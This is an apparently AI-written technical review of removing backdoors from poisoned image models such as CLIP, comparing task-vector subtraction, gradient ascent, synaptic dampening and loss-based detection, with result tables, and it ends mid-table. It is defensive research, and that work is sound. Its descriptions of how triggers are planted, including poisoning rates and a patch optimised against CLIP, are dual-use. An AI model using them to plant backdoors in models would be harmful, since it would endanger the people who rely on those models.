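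The inequality also assumes that examples are drawn independently at random, while UBT picks the most suspicious pairs by rank and then combines every selected image with every selected caption. It selects about 71 of 500,000 training pairs, which yield about 5,000 combinations, equal in number to 1% of the training pairs. With $n=71$, $\delta=0.05$ and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound on the gap is 0.23 even if the KL term is zero. If the KL term is 100, the bound is 0.87, which is almost no constraint because the gap cannot exceed 1.

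Liu and colleagues say the bound is not tight and cannot give an accurate size for the forget set, and they chose 1% by experiment. Abdelraheem and colleagues found in their experiments that enlarging TBAR's forget set brought no clear improvement, and concluded that identifying the right thing to forget matters more than the amount of data.

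## Experiments in which the poisoned examples are known

The fairest test of a forgetting step gives the defender the right examples from the start, because a failure then can't come from the search for them. The most thorough such test on CLIP is the TBAR study of October 2025, in which Abdelraheem and colleagues gave the defender the true trigger and the attacker's target. They compared TBAR, which learns the trigger as a task vector and subtracts it, with plain gradient ascent on the same examples.

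### How the experiments work

The main experiments use two CLIP models, the smaller ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. Abdelraheem and colleagues planted each backdoor in the usual setup, with 1,500 poisoned "banana" pairs among 500,000, and fine-tuned both encoders for ten passes.

The forget set has 1,500 newly triggered pairs from the same source and none of the original poisoned pairs. TBAR learns its task vector from this set, and gradient ascent uses the same set. Both methods use the settings that planted the backdoor, including the learning rate and batch size, and neither uses a retain set.

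The coefficient $\alpha$, which scales TBAR's subtraction, was chosen on 5,000 class-balanced images from ImageNet's training set, and the final measurements were taken on ImageNet's validation images. A defender who has the trigger can add it to any image and so measure both attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA) for each candidate $\alpha$.

### Results on the two CLIP models

Each cell gives CA and then ASR, in per cent.

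| Model | Trigger | Backdoored | After gradient ascent | After TBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | BadNets | 61.69 / 84.48 | 59.89 / 7.95 | 59.28 / 0.38 |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 61.39 / 99.67 | 59.92 / 0.01 | 60.46 / 0.09 |
| ViT-B/32 | WaNet | 61.32 / 93.12 | 58.71 / 0.04 | 60.14 / 0.05 |
| ViT-B/32 | SIG | 61.36 / 99.01 | 58.25 / 0.10 | 59.02 / 0.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | BadNets | 74.89 / 99.93 | 74.08 / 0.00 | 74.16 / 0.14 |
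| ViT-L/14 | Blended | 74.76 / 99.94 | 73.42 / 0.00 | 74.25 / 0.19 |
| ViT-L/14 | WaNet | 74.76 / 99.80 | 73.17 / 0.02 | 74.08 / 0.19 |
| ViT-L/14 | BadCLIP | 74.83 / 99.97 | 73.20 / 0.02 | 72.67 / 0.14 |

Both methods brought ASR below 0.5% in every row except BadNets on the smaller model, where gradient ascent left the trigger working on about one image in 13.

TBAR lost less clean accuracy than ascent in six of the eight rows, but the gap exceeds one point only for WaNet on ViT-B/32. Since clean accuracy after repair can vary by up to about two points between random seeds, the table is weak evidence that TBAR preserves it better than a well-timed run of ascent.

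TBAR lost the most clean accuracy (CA) under BadCLIP, the patch optimised against CLIP itself. On ViT-B/32, CA fell by 4.83 points, from 61.41% to 56.58%, while ascent lost 2.96 points. Abdelraheem and colleagues report in their abstract that TBAR retains 96% of clean accuracy on average, but the share varies by trigger. On ViT-B/32, the model kept 98% under Blended and WaNet but 92% under BadCLIP.

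A likely reason is that the BadCLIP patch has more in common with real bananas than the BadNets patch does. Abdelraheem and colleagues optimised it using 1,800 real images of the target, whereas a BadNets patch is random noise. If the BadCLIP patch works partly through the features CLIP uses to recognise bananas, removing the backdoor should reduce clean accuracy more.

The ImageNet figures could understate the accuracy lost to TBAR, because the images used to choose $\alpha$ also come from ImageNet. However, the losses were no worse on two other datasets, SUN397 (photographs of places) and CIFAR100 (small pictures of 100 kinds of object). After TBAR removed BadNets, Blended or WaNet from ViT-B/32, accuracy on SUN397 fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. On CIFAR100, it fell by 0.8 points for WaNet and rose by 0.3 for Blended.

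A low ASR does not rule out trigger shifting. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, found trigger shifting after plain ascent on text classifiers and added a penalty that limits the strength of the ascent. The CLIP results do not include how often triggered images are classified correctly, so we can't tell whether it happened there too.

It is also unclear why either method works as well as it does when every caption in a batch names a banana, given the cancellation that theory predicts there. This applies to TBAR too, because its extra training minimises the same loss on the same kind of batch.

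### The effect of model size

Across the BadNets, Blended, WaNet and BadCLIP attacks, TBAR lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2.3 points on ViT-B/32 and 1.0 on ViT-L/14. Gradient ascent lowered it by an average of 2.2 and 1.3 points, respectively. Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute the larger model's smaller losses to weight disentanglement, which earlier work on model editing suggests is stronger in larger models.

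A simpler explanation, that the larger model tolerates small weight changes better whatever their purpose, may fit the numbers equally well. Planting the four backdoors lowered CA by an average of 1.9 points on ViT-B/32 and 0.7 on ViT-L/14. ViT-B/32 lost about 2.5 times as much CA as ViT-L/14 from the attack and about 2.3 times as much from the TBAR repair. Measuring the disentanglement error on both models would help separate the two explanations, but the published measurements are for ViT-B/32.

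### Classifiers fine-tuned for one task

In the caption experiments, the original CLIP has higher ImageNet accuracy than any of the backdoored models. By that measure, the fine-tuning brought no benefit, and a defender with a copy of the original could go back to it. There is more to preserve in a repair if the model also learned something useful from the fine-tuning.

Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning ViT-B/32 to classify one dataset at a time. They trained only the image encoder and poisoned 3% of the training images. The target label was "river" for SUN397 and "orange" for CIFAR100 and ImageNet. They set aside 2,000 images before training and added the trigger to them to make the forget set. The accuracies below are averages over four seeds, and the last column gives the accuracy lost in unlearning as a share of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning.

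| Dataset | Trigger | CA of original CLIP | CA backdoored | CA after TBAR | ASR after TBAR | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | BadNets | 61.46 | 74.43 | 70.68 | 1.25 | 29% |
| SUN397 | Blended | 61.46 | 74.72 | 73.36 | 0.00 | 10% |
| SUN397 | WaNet | 61.46 | 74.71 | 73.31 | 0.00 | 11% |
| CIFAR100 | BadNets | 62.46 | 88.77 | 85.61 | 0.02 | 12% |
| CIFAR100 | Blended | 62.46 | 88.71 | 85.17 | 0.18 | 13% |
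| CIFAR100 | WaNet | 62.46 | 88.66 | 87.61 | 0.04 | 4% |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 59.58 | 67.23 | 63.85 | 1.96 | 44% |
| ImageNet | Blended | 59.58 | 67.50 | 66.06 | 0.00 | 18% |
| ImageNet | WaNet | 59.58 | 67.64 | 65.77 | 0.00 | 23% |

Unlearning reduced ASR from above 91% to below 2% in every case. It lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, so the repaired models kept about 97% of their earlier clean accuracy. The last column is more informative for someone who fine-tuned the model to improve it at a task. Removing BadNets from the ImageNet classifier lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points, nearly half of the 7.7 points that fine-tuning had added.

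Unlearning also removed BadNets less reliably than the averages suggest. On SUN397, the mean ASR was 1.25% with a standard deviation of 2.37 across the four seeds, which is about what three runs near zero and one near 5% would produce.

The repair usually lowered CA more on other kinds of network. On a ConvNeXt, a convolutional image encoder that also learned from captions, removing BadNets from the SUN397 classifier lowered CA from 76.99% to 67.48% and left ASR at 5.11%. Removing Blended and WaNet lowered CA by 1.7 to 3.7 points. Abdelraheem and colleagues also tried a transformer pretrained with DINO, a method that uses images without captions. On CIFAR100, its CA fell about five points under both Blended and WaNet, though ASR fell almost to zero. The loss in CA therefore depends on the architecture and pretraining as well as on the trigger.

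### Evidence that the trigger has its own direction

The disentanglement measurements come from these single-task classifiers, and the error was low for BadNets, Blended and WaNet alike.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) avoid the partial circularity of those measurements in *Backdoor Vectors*. They fine-tuned one CLIP model on clean data and another on poisoned data for the same task, then subtracted the clean model's weights from the poisoned model's to get the backdoor's vector. When they added larger multiples of this vector to the clean model, ASR rose steeply while clean accuracy stayed nearly the same. A defender can't compute the vector, because it requires the clean model, but the result supports the idea that a backdoor lies along a direction in the weights that has little effect on accuracy on clean images.

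If that direction depends on the trigger and not on the dataset, subtracting a vector taken from one backdoored model should remove the backdoor from another. Abdelraheem and colleagues took trigger vectors from the backdoored ImageNet classifiers and subtracted them from the CIFAR100 and SUN397 classifiers. The CIFAR100 models had the same trigger and target ("orange") as the ImageNet models, while the SUN397 models had the same trigger but a different target ("river").

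| Trigger | Repaired model | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR100 | 88.82 | 84.59 | 99.93 | 0.02 |
| BadNets | SUN397 | 74.76 | 69.29 | 91.20 | 0.99 |
| Blended | CIFAR100 | 88.78 | 84.49 | 99.98 | 0.48 |
| Blended | SUN397 | 74.81 | 62.91 | 99.85 | 5.08 |
| WaNet | CIFAR100 | 88.78 | 87.43 | 99.80 | 0.53 |
| WaNet | SUN397 | 74.91 | 73.84 | 99.80 | 1.72 |

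A vector learned from images labelled "orange" disabled a trigger that made the model answer "river". Subtracting the vector therefore probably interferes with the model's detection of the trigger, not only with the link from the trigger to one answer. The borrowed vector did worse on SUN397 with the Blended attack, where it lowered clean accuracy by 11.9 points and left ASR at 5%. The vector learned from SUN397 itself lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and brought ASR to zero.

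Pawlak and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added vectors instead of subtracting them. A second backdoor vector strengthened the first attack considerably if the two patches differed only in random seed or position, and less if they had different target classes or came from different tasks. Investigators who have analysed one infected model could therefore reuse its vector on others, provided that all the models were trained from the same pretrained weights. They would still need to check clean accuracy and attack success rate on each model.

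### What belongs in the forget set

In an experiment on BadNets, Abdelraheem and colleagues varied the number of triggered pairs, tested TBAR after a single pass over each set, and found no clear gain from a larger forget set. This is plausible when the model learns the same rule from every example, because extra pairs are then mostly redundant. If they lengthen the task vector by adding training steps, a smaller $\alpha$ compensates.

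The content of the forget set mattered more. They also mixed clean and triggered images in the forget sets, and for all three single-task datasets a larger share of triggered images gave a better trade-off between CA and ASR. A clean image with its correct label adds ordinary knowledge to the task vector that the defender subtracts. A defender who is unsure about some examples therefore has reason to leave them out, at least when the remaining ones all carry the trigger.

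These experiments don't establish how many examples a forget set needs when it consists of real poison found in the training data. Every example made with a known trigger shows the complete pattern, but the examples found in training data may cover only some of the attacker's triggers. Adding more examples of a trigger already in the set would not cover the missing ones.

### Why ascent worked here and failed elsewhere

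Abdelraheem and colleagues were surprised that plain ascent worked on CLIP, because earlier work on smaller models had produced poor results. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned sample as the forget set. No method undid every kind of poisoning tested, even with a fairly large computing budget. Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models are easier to repair because clean and triggered behaviour are disentangled in their weights.

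The two studies also used different attacks, which may explain their different results as much as the models do. The image attacks of Pawelczyk and colleagues had no trigger. One made tiny changes to training pictures so that the classifier would mislabel a particular test picture, but left the training pictures' labels correct. Gradient ascent on such a sample lowers the model's confidence in a true label. In the CLIP experiments, every poisoned image has a false caption and the same trigger, so ascent directly counteracts the behaviour the defender wants to remove.

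Backdoors in small classifiers are a closer comparison. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning methods, includes a test in which a backdoor is planted in a ResNet-18 with 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, all of which the defender has identified. From these results and those for deliberately wrong labels, *MUBox* concludes that how well unlearning works varies significantly with the type and setting of the attack. Outside CLIP, then, unlearning may not repair a model well even when every poisoned example is known.

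### When to stop

On CLIP, gradient ascent could match TBAR after one or two passes over the forget set. With more passes, gradient ascent often reduced clean accuracy sharply, while TBAR's results stayed about the same.

One pass over 1,500 pairs in batches of 128 is about 12 weight updates. The listed settings also include a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises over the first 50 updates. If the ascent runs kept that warm-up, the learning rate was still rising when the damage began, and the second pass had nearly three times the total step size of the first. A dozen updates could then be the difference between too little ascent and too much, so a defender would do better to test the model every few updates than once per pass.

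Besides its bounded training loss, TBAR has the advantage in this comparison that the defender can shrink $\alpha$ after a long run, while the ascent baseline has no such control. The results are also fairly insensitive to the exact $\alpha$. For WaNet on the single-task classifiers, raising $\alpha$ from 10% below its best value to 10% above lowered CA by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and ASR at the lower value was still at most 0.11%. A defender could give ascent the same control by saving the weights before and after the run and choosing a point between them. Without that test, it is hard to tell how much of TBAR's stability comes from learning the vector by descent and how much from rescaling it afterwards.

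Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) show in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that the choice of stopping point can easily mislead. They applied ascent to small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the results with models retrained without the forget set. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. With a forget set of 10 random images, a few runs from a large grid of settings appeared to succeed, but finding them required looking at the final evaluation first. The researchers consider this way of selecting the best run biased.

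Their main explanation applies less to backdoors. A model retrained without some randomly chosen images should classify those images about as well as it classifies test images, so an unlearning method that makes the original model misclassify them moves it away from the retrained model. But a model retrained without poisoned pairs should not associate the poisoned images with the attacker's captions. Ascent on those pairs therefore at least starts in the right direction, and a natural point to stop is when the ASR reaches that of a clean model, which was 0.00% in the experiments of Abdelraheem and colleagues.

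### What the defender must already know

To use that stopping value, the defender has to measure ASR, which requires the trigger. Clean accuracy (CA) can't replace ASR, because the $\alpha$ with the highest CA is usually zero, which leaves the backdoor in place. The defender could avoid choosing zero by deciding in advance how much accuracy to give up, but still would not know whether that was enough to remove the backdoor.

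The known-trigger experiments also assume that the defender can attach captions naming the attacker's target and train the vector with the attacker's learning rate, batch size and schedule. Someone repairing a downloaded model would have to guess these settings. A wrong guess may matter, because *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic* reports that task vectors for vision-language models are highly sensitive to the fine-tuning configuration, which makes unlearning with them unstable. Abdelraheem and colleagues varied the number of passes, the size of the forget set and the coefficient, but those tests do not show what happens when the defender's training recipe differs from the attacker's.

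A defender will seldom have all this information, though a company might if it finds the script that poisoned its data. More often the defender will have some suspicious pairs from the training set. The defender can cut a visible patch out of these images and paste it onto others, but the slight warp of WaNet is much harder to copy. Even without copying the trigger, the defender could split the pairs into two groups, forget one, and use the other to check whether the model still follows the attacker's captions. This check would cover only the triggers in the pairs already found.

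## Experiments in which only part of the poison is found

A defender who searches a large training set will usually miss some of the poison, and any repair that trains on the remaining data can teach the model the trigger again. Deletion for privacy avoids this problem because people name the records they want removed. Goel and colleagues use the term "corrective unlearning" for the harder case, in which the defender knows only some of the harmful examples.

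### How missed poison restores the backdoor

Suppose an attacker poisons 500 of 50,000 training images and the defender finds 50 of them. The retain set then holds 49,500 clean images and 450 poisoned ones. In ordinary training, as in gradient ascent, each image pushes on the logit of its given label with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the label's current probability. While the backdoor works, the model fits both clean and poisoned images well, and the poisoned ones supply about 1% of the total push.

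If a forgetting step breaks the backdoor, $p$ might fall to 0.01 on the poisoned images and stay at 0.99 on the clean ones. The clean images then contribute a combined push of 495 (49,500 × 0.01), and the poisoned ones contribute 446 (450 × 0.99). The poisoned images make up fewer than 1% of the total but supply almost half of the push, and all of their share goes towards relearning the trigger. A retain term therefore opposes the repair most strongly right after the backdoor is broken.

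Goel and colleagues point out that a partial list also creates a statistical problem, because the defender has to infer from the found examples what the missed ones have in common. Learning theory suggests that this may be impossible when the defender has found only a few examples and the manipulation is subtle.

### What failed in the 2024 benchmark

Goel and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and the larger WideResNet-28x10 on CIFAR-100. In the main experiment, they put a small white patch in the corner of 500 of the 50,000 training images and relabelled them as class zero. They then gave each repair method between 10% and 100% of the 500 poisoned images and measured how often the repaired model predicted the true label on test images with the patch.

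Retraining from scratch brought no improvement when the defender had found less than 80% of the poison. Even finding 80% was not enough, because 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training set, remained in the data. Fine-tuning on the retain set did poorly for the same reason, as did Scrub, which raises the loss on the forget set and then trains on the retain set to restore other abilities. BadT failed for a different reason. It trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the found poison, so the model learns random answers for those images instead of correct ones.

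Scrub did much better on PCam, a medical image dataset with only two classes. Moving away from the attacker's label there leaves only the correct one, so trigger shifting can't occur.

### Selective synaptic dampening

One method worked with only 10% of the poison. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which came out of research on privacy, does no training at all. It looks for weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole, and shrinks them:

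$$\theta_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}\min\left(\lambda\,\dfrac{F_i}{F_i^{f}},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } F_i^{f}>\kappa F_i\\[6pt]\theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $F_i^{f}$ is the importance of weight $i$ to the forget set, and $F_i$ is its importance to all the training data. Importance is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, roughly the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The threshold $\kappa$ determines which weights shrink, and $\lambda$ determines how much. With $\kappa=10$ and $\lambda=1$, a weight that is 50 times as important to the found poison as to all the training data shrinks to a fiftieth of its value, while one that is 5 times as important doesn't change.

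Missed poison does little harm here because it only affects each weight's overall importance, which is an average over the training images. If 1% of those images carry the trigger, a weight used only for the trigger has an overall importance about a hundredth of its importance to the found poison, so it is easy to identify. No training follows, so the model cannot relearn the trigger from the missed images.

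Averaged over the shares of poison found, SSD lowered clean accuracy by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while the other methods left it the same or slightly higher. The results also depended heavily on $\kappa$ and $\lambda$.

SSD failed completely on a second kind of corruption, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They attribute the difference to how each kind of damage is distributed across the weights. For the patch, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the forget set as to the rest of the data, while for the swapped labels the highest ratio was below 200. A trigger seems to depend on a few specialised weights, whereas confusion between cats and dogs is spread over weights that the model also needs for other things.

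### How Potion reduced the loss of accuracy

In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster still shrink weights, but they choose $\kappa$ and measure importance differently. Together, these changes cut the average loss of clean accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 points.

Goel and colleagues chose their settings by a score that gave equal weight to validation accuracy and the share of found poison whose predicted class changed. Schoepf and Foster object that some poisoned images, about a tenth if they are chosen at random from CIFAR-10, really do belong to the attacker's class. A correct repair doesn't change the predictions for those images, so a search that rewards every change will damage the model to flip the last few. They also point out that accuracy on the contaminated training data falls when a repair works, because the model stops predicting the false labels of the missed poison.

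The PTN (Poison Trigger Neutralisation) search starts with a mild setting and strengthens it step by step. It stops once the model's agreement with the attacker's labels on the found poison has fallen to 20% of its original level. A defender can use this stopping rule without knowing the trigger, but it is reliable only if forgetting the found examples also means forgetting the trigger.

The second change concerns importance. A variant of SSD called LF replaces the Fisher information with the sensitivity of the model's output $f(x;\theta)$:

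$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k;\theta)\rVert^{w}}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

LF uses $w=2$, and the new version, XLF, uses $w=1$. Since the derivative of $\lVert f\rVert^2$ is $2\lVert f\rVert$ times the derivative of $\lVert f\rVert$, squaring gives extra weight to images with large outputs. Schoepf and Foster argue that squaring also produces more importance values near zero. If a weight's overall importance is wrongly estimated as near zero, its ratio becomes huge and the method shrinks it, even if the model depends on it.

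The results below are averages over both CIFAR datasets, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images and 10% to 100% of them found. "Poison healed" is accuracy on triggered images relative to a model retrained without any poison.

| Repair | Poison healed | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retraining without the found poison | 40.68% | −0.04 (a gain) |
| SSD with the original search | 83.41% | 5.68 |
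| SSD with PTN | 87.52% | 3.76 |
| LF with PTN | 92.49% | 2.62 |
| XLF with PTN | 93.72% | 1.41 |

The better search accounts for 1.92 of the 4.27 points saved, and the two changes in the importance measure account for 1.14 and 1.21. When SSD is used with both searches, the new search leaves 66% of the original damage. Schoepf and Foster credit the search with more, saying that it leaves 46%, but their figure compares SSD under the old search with LF under the new one.

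In the extreme case, the defender finds only one poisoned image. XLF then healed 68% of the poison on average, and SSD healed none. The stopping rule is weak here because it ends the search as soon as one prediction changes. Coarser steps, which overshoot that point, raised the share healed from 68% to 81% but lowered clean accuracy by another 0.6 points.

### Missed poison in a pretrained model

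These results come from small networks with no pretraining. To test something closer to current practice, Schoepf and Foster fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned data using their CIFAR settings. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell gives the percentage of poison healed.

| Data and trigger | No repair | Retraining without the found poison | SSD with PTN | XLF with PTN | Clean accuracy lost by XLF (points) |
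|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 12.6 | 25.8 | 86.0 | 97.3 | 0.5 |
| Imagenette, patch in a random corner | 56.3 | 65.4 | 74.7 | 97.7 | 1.6 |
| Imagenette, sinusoidal stripes | 14.3 | 26.2 | 28.8 | 80.8 | 2.1 |
| Full ImageNet, fixed patch | 11.0 | 39.8 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 0.4 |

Pretrained models still relearned the trigger from missed poison, as the retraining column shows. With the same model and data, SSD healed 86% of the poison when the trigger was a patch but only 29% when it was stripes across the whole image, perhaps because the stripes share more features, and so more weights, with ordinary pictures.

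RELOAD, a later method from *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, takes one ascent step, resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set and then fine-tunes on the remaining data. When the defender had found only 10 of 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it restored high accuracy on the affected images. The fine-tuning data still includes the other 90, so it is not obvious why the trigger doesn't regain its effect.

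RELOAD does not transfer directly to CLIP. It computes the forget set's gradient by subtracting the retain set's gradient from the full dataset's, which requires a loss that is a sum over separate examples. In CLIP, the loss on each pair depends on the other pairs in the batch. The paper leaves models trained with this kind of loss to future work.

### Failures with all the poison known

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the defender all the poison, so missed examples can't explain the unlearning failures they found. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model, on film reviews. Between 1.5% and 2.5% of the image data was poisoned. They allowed each of eight unlearning methods up to 10% of the compute used in the original training.

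The attacks were very different from one another, and so were the results.

- One attack aimed to lower accuracy on all images. Plain fine-tuning on the clean remainder undid most of the damage, raising accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7% with 1,250 poisoned images. Gradient ascent reduced the model to random guessing.
- Another added faint random noise to correctly labelled images. This hardly changes what the model does, and the test of unlearning was whether the noise still showed up in the model's gradients. Ascent removed part of this trace from the ResNet-18, but accuracy fell from about 90% to between 62% and 72%.
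- A third made the image classifier mislabel one chosen test picture. Ascent helped somewhat, again at a cost of well over 10 points.
- The attack on GPT-2 was a true backdoor. All 355 training reviews containing the word "Disney" carried a false answer, and the model learned to give that answer whenever the word appeared. Ascent did not bring the improvement it had brought on the ResNet-18.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. First, poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. Second, poison moves the weights at right angles to the gradients of clean data, so training on clean data can't move them back. They support both explanations with experiments on simple linear models.

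The second explanation fits what Zhang and colleagues measured for backdoors, but it applies only to methods that train on clean data. Gradient ascent probably failed against the image attacks because their poisoned pictures had correct labels.

*MUBox* reports much better results for unlearning when all the poisoned examples are known, at least for patches. In its test with 5,000 patched CIFAR-10 images, most methods removed the backdoor from the ResNet-18 and kept accuracy high. Of the five that did not, four were entries in a 2023 unlearning competition, and the fifth, L-CODEC, made the model assign every image to the attacker's class. Deliberately swapped labels were harder to remove than the patch. Several methods restored accuracy on the affected class, but the model still reproduced the false labels it had memorised.

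### Explaining the conflict with CLIP

On CLIP, by contrast, short runs of gradient ascent usually worked, which Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute to scale and pretraining. The other studies only partly support this explanation. In *MUBox*, Scrub, which includes ascent, removed the patch backdoor from a small network with no pretraining, so pretraining is not necessary. The GPT-2 result suggests that it is not sufficient either, even in a model with more than twice as many parameters as the smaller CLIP model. Pretraining may still affect whether the repair needs clean data to protect accuracy, since Scrub used a clean retain set and ascent on CLIP did not.

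There is better evidence that the kind of attack affects the result, because several studies varied the attack while holding the model fixed. SSD removed the effect of patches but not of swapped labels, and it worked far better against patches than against stripes. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute SSD's failure in their tests to their attacks, which they call more adversarial than those in earlier work. The GPT-2 backdoor is harder to explain this way, because it had a trigger and false answers, as the CLIP attacks do. However, its trigger was an ordinary word that the model had already learned, whereas CLIP has no learned meaning for a noise patch.

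The purity of the forget set doesn't explain the differences between the tests with poison, because Goel and colleagues, Schoepf and Foster, Pawelczyk and colleagues and *MUBox* all used forget sets that contained only poison. The problem for Goel and colleagues was a contaminated retain set, which ascent on CLIP avoided by not using one. Purity may matter more when the defender has to search for the poison, as in the CleanCLIP study, where an attempt at unlearning failed.

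Two differences in method also make the conflict look larger than it is. Pawelczyk and colleagues may have run ascent for too long. Their model's score fell from 70% or more to 10%, which is far past any sensible stopping point, and further passes often did serious damage on CLIP too. The studies also define success differently, and some of the CLIP repairs might fail Goel and colleagues' stricter test.

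The kind of attack and when unlearning stops probably explain most of the conflict between results, and undetected poison explains the failures in Goel and colleagues' benchmark. The evidence for pretraining as an explanation comes from comparing studies that differ in almost everything else.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would use one architecture, such as the ViT-B/32 image encoder, and one dataset, such as CIFAR-100. Researchers would start half of the models from CLIP's weights and half from random weights. They would poison some models with patched, falsely labeled images and others with a trigger-free attack that uses correct labels, and bring the patch backdoors to the same strength before any repair. They would then apply the same ascent procedure to every model and, every few updates, measure clean accuracy, attack success and true-label accuracy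 on the affected images.

If pretraining matters more than the kind of attack, ascent should remove the patch with little loss of clean accuracy in the pretrained models and a large loss in the others. If the kind of attack matters more, ascent should remove the patch but fail on the correctly labelled poison from either starting point.

Researchers would need to test purity separately, by adding clean examples to the forget set while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. To measure the effect of missed poison, they would keep the forget set pure, vary the share of poison found, and run gradient ascent with and without a retain set that contains the missed poison. If the main obstacle is that the retain set re-teaches the backdoor, ascent without it should work almost as well with 10% of the poison as with all of it.

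## Searching the training data for examples to forget

When a defender has the training set but no list of poisoned examples, recall and precision measure how well an automatic rule picks the forget set. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the rule flags, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

High precision is difficult when poison is rare. In the usual CLIP test, 1,500 of 500,000 pairs carry the trigger. A rule that found all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean pairs would flag about 6,500 pairs in total, of which 23% would be poison. At the 0.01% poisoning rate that Carlini and Terzis used, its precision would be 1%. Studies of ordinary classifiers often poison 5% or 10% of the images, so the same rule would have much higher precision there.

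### Poison that a model learns early

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) planted nine kinds of backdoor in a small classifier, each time poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10. In every case the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six of the nine it was almost zero on the poisoned images after two passes over the data. A trigger is a single pattern that always comes with the same label, so it is easier to learn than the varied features of real objects. They argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this fast drop in loss, because a trigger that is hard to learn needs more poisoned images to work.

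Simply deleting the low-loss images after a few passes is not enough. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and after about 20 passes many clean images have a low one. The method, ABL, therefore widens the gap by replacing the loss $\ell$ of each example in early training with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell,\qquad \gamma=0.5$$

Whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5, a probability of 61% for its label, ABL raises the loss again at the next step. This keeps the loss on clean images near 0.5, but the loss on poisoned images falls too fast for the correction to stop it. ABL then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and continues training, using gradient ascent on those examples and gradient descent on the rest.

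ABL isolates 1% of the training data, so if 5,000 of 50,000 images carry the trigger, it isolates at most 500 of them and keeps training on the other 4,500. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that isolating 1% is enough even when half the data is poisoned. This may be because ABL averages the loss separately over the isolated images and the rest, so the 500 isolated images count as much as the other 49,500 together. The 4,500 missed images make up only 9% of their group, so gradient ascent on the isolated images outweighs training on the missed ones by about eleven to one.

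Later tests of ABL were less favourable. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and found that ABL cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.1% for BadNets and 4.4% for Blended, but left it at 81.2% for WaNet and at 99.6% or higher for two attacks that change only the labels. ABL lowered clean accuracy by an average of 4.2 points across eleven attacks. ABL's effectiveness also depends on the network. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025), which tested ABL with 10% poison, WaNet's ASR ended at 4% on a small WideResNet and 56% on a ResNet-18.

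ABL also assumes that much more of the training data is poisoned than the 1% it isolates. In a dataset of 3 million web pairs, 1% is 30,000 pairs, a hundred times the 300 that Carlini and Terzis poisoned.

A confidence threshold can replace the fixed share. *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (Li, 2024) first trains a shallow vision transformer on the suspect data. This model has too few layers to learn much about ordinary images but learns a trigger easily, so the images it classifies with high confidence are likely to be poisoned. The full model then learns from images on which the shallow model is less than 95% confident, and takes gradient ascent steps on the others as they accumulate. With BadNets triggers in 10% of CIFAR-10 images, this rule had a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which works out to a precision of 65%. With triggers in 2%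 of the images, recall was 75% and precision only 14%.

### Two attempts on CLIP

Bansal and colleagues tried twice to carry ABL over to CLIP, and both attempts failed. In each, they trained a model from scratch on poisoned data, using the ordinary CLIP loss on the unflagged pairs and adding a penalty on the flagged ones:

$$\frac{\alpha}{|D_p|}\sum_{i\in D_p}\langle I_i,T_i\rangle^2$$

Here $D_p$ is the set of flagged pairs and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. Because the cosine is squared, the penalty is smallest when the image and caption embeddings are at right angles. Unlike plain gradient ascent, it therefore doesn't keep pushing the embeddings apart once they are unrelated.

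Bansal and colleagues first used OpenAI's CLIP as a detector. A model that has never seen the trigger should give a low similarity score to a photograph of a dog paired with a caption about a banana, so they flagged the 10,000 pairs with the lowest similarity. Their second attempt relied on early learning, as ABL does. When a CLIP model is trained on poisoned data, the similarity of poisoned pairs rises much faster than that of clean ones. Using a model trained on 1.5 million pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, they flagged the 5,000 pairs with the highest similarity at the eighth pass.

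| Rule | Trigger | Poison found | Recall | Precision | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest similarity in clean CLIP | BadNets | 970 of 1,500 | 65% | 9.7% | 99.89% |
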